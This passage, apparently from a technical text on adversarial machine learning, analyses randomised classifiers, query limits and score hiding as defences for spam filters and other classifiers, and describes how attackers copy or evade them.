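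### When choosing at random is worth it

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, ask how often a defender with two classifiers should use each. Classifier 1 has an error rate of $e_1$ and classifier 2 has a lower or equal rate, $e_2$. They disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs, and the defender uses classifier 1 with probability $p$. The attacker sees a very large number of labelled inputs and fits a single classifier to them. He does best by copying whichever one the defender uses more, and his copy is then wrong about a single answer with probability

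$$\Delta \min(p, 1-p).$$

The defender's own error rate without an attack is $e_2 + p(e_1 - e_2)$. If he gives weight $\beta$ to misleading the attacker and $1-\beta$ to accuracy, then raising $p$ from 0 towards $1/2$ changes his payoff at the constant rate

$$\beta \Delta - (1-\beta)(e_1 - e_2).$$

Above $p = 1/2$, both parts of the payoff get worse or stay the same. The best choice is therefore $p = 1/2$ if this rate is positive and $p = 0$ if it is negative. The best $p$ jumps between these two values when the rate changes sign, rather than shifting gradually towards the better classifier.

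Vorobeychik and Li then model what the attacker does with his copy. If he chooses an input to evade one of the classifiers, the attack always works on that classifier and, in the model, works on the other with probability $1 - \Delta$. His chance of success is $1 - \Delta + p\Delta$ if he attacks classifier 1 and $1 - p\Delta$ if he attacks classifier 2. Whatever the error rates, the defender should set $p = 1/2$, which makes the two chances equal and leaves the attacker with a success rate of $1 - \Delta/2$.

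This protection is small if both classifiers are accurate. With error rates of 5% and 10%, they can disagree on at most 15% of inputs, so the attack still succeeds at least 92.5% of the time. The error rate on ordinary mail rises from 5% to 7.5%. In tests on the Enron e-mail data, Vorobeychik and Li trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features and chose between them at random. This made the system harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew and the two classifiers became more alike.

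When an attacker tampers with many inputs without choosing them carefully, the defender in the model usually does best by using only the more accurate classifier. The attacker's success depends little on which classifier is in use, so the defender gains little by accepting the extra errors of the less accurate one. Vorobeychik and Li consider ordinary spam closer to this case and spear phishing (fraudulent mail written for a particular victim) closer to attacks on hand-picked inputs.

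The value of $1 - \Delta$ is the model's weak point, because it depends on the assumption that two classifiers disagree about an attacker's input no more often than about ordinary ones. Perdomo and Singer's five classifiers were each over 97% accurate, so any two disagreed on less than 6% of ordinary test images. Under the model, a change that fools one classifier should also fool another at least 94% of the time, but in the experiment it almost never did. These classifiers were unusually diverse because they relied on mostly different pixels, but randomising can still protect better than the model implies when the attacker has copied only one of the classifiers.

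### Can repeated queries average out the noise?

An attacker can often remove the randomness by submitting the same message several times. If the defender picks evenly at random between two classifiers that disagree about a message, ten queries have only a 0.2% chance of all returning the same label. The attacker can therefore tell which messages the classifiers disagree about, and look for one that always gets the label he wants. The copying error of $\Delta/2$ in the model doesn't prevent this, because it comes from predicting a random answer with a single fixed classifier. Vorobeychik and Li accept that an attacker who can find an input that fools every classifier will always succeed, however the defender randomises.

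Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a more thorough form of randomisation in 2014, in which the defender learns a distribution over classifiers and draws a new classifier from it for every query. If the weights and constant of a two-class linear filter follow a normal distribution, the score of a fixed message is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The filter blocks the message with probability $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is $1/2$ where $\mu = 0$, which is the boundary of the filter with average weights.

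The attacker can find that boundary by repeating each query and taking a majority vote. If the filter blocks a message 60% of the time, about 230 queries are enough to identify the more common label with at least 99% confidence. The attacker needs more repeats close to the boundary, but doesn't have to get very close. The noise multiplies the number of queries by hundreds, which could matter to a spammer with few accounts, but it doesn't stop the attacker from learning the average weights.

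Randomising also forces the attacker to make a larger change if he wants reliable evasion. Suppose a message has a mean score of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the mean to 0 gets the message through half the time. Getting it through 98% of the time means lowering the mean to about $-2$, which takes a 40% larger change if the standard deviation stays the same. The randomness also makes the filter block some legitimate messages, including about 16% of those with a mean score of $-1$.

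A spammer may not need every message to get through. If the original message has a mean score of 2, each unaltered copy has a 2.3% chance of getting through, so 30 copies give about an even chance that at least one arrives. The defender can prevent this by making the random draw depend on the message, so that identical messages are always classified the same way. But the spammer can then get a fresh draw for each copy by adding a different irrelevant word to it.

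### Limits on queries and scores

A limit on queries only stops attackers who need many of them. In Lowd and Meek's good word attacks, simulated spammers who couldn't send test messages had to add about 4 times as many words against naive Bayes as those who could, and about 17 times as many against the maximum entropy filter. A strict query limit would therefore have made their spam much longer but would not have stopped it.

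Such a limit is also hard to enforce. A spammer can make a label query by sending a message to an e-mail account he owns, so the provider can only limit queries by limiting mail. If each account could receive 1,000 messages a day, a spammer with 60 accounts could send 60,000 test messages a day. A limit low enough to hinder him could also block newsletters and receipts sent to a busy customer.

Linear classifiers may need stricter query limits than other types. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* relates the number of queries an attacker needs to the entropy of the decision boundary, a measure of the attacker's uncertainty about its position. For a simple two-dimensional problem, it proves that attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier (which gives each input the label of the closest training example) requires queries in proportion to the size of the training set. It argues that linear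 classifiers might be far less secure against an attacker with few queries. This makes sense because more training examples can add bends to a nearest-neighbour boundary, while a linear classifier keeps the same number of weights.

Hiding the scores gives limited protection. With unrounded scores, an attacker can copy the newsgroup filter in 61,189 queries. If he sees only labels and needs about 20 queries to measure each weight, he needs about 1.2 million queries for one facet. Rounding the scores protects less than hiding them. If a system rounds to the nearest $0.1$, an attacker can still work out a weight to within $0.001$ by raising the word count by 100 instead of 1. Binary features prevent this, but a single change still reveals large weights, which are the most useful for evasion.

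Many legitimate uses also depend on the scores. A moderator may check the least certain decisions first, and a company may need to set its own threshold because losing an order is worse for it than receiving a few spam messages. If a lender stopped showing rejected applicants the nearest application it would approve, attackers would lose the counterfactuals that make the model easy to copy, but honest applicants would no longer learn what to change.
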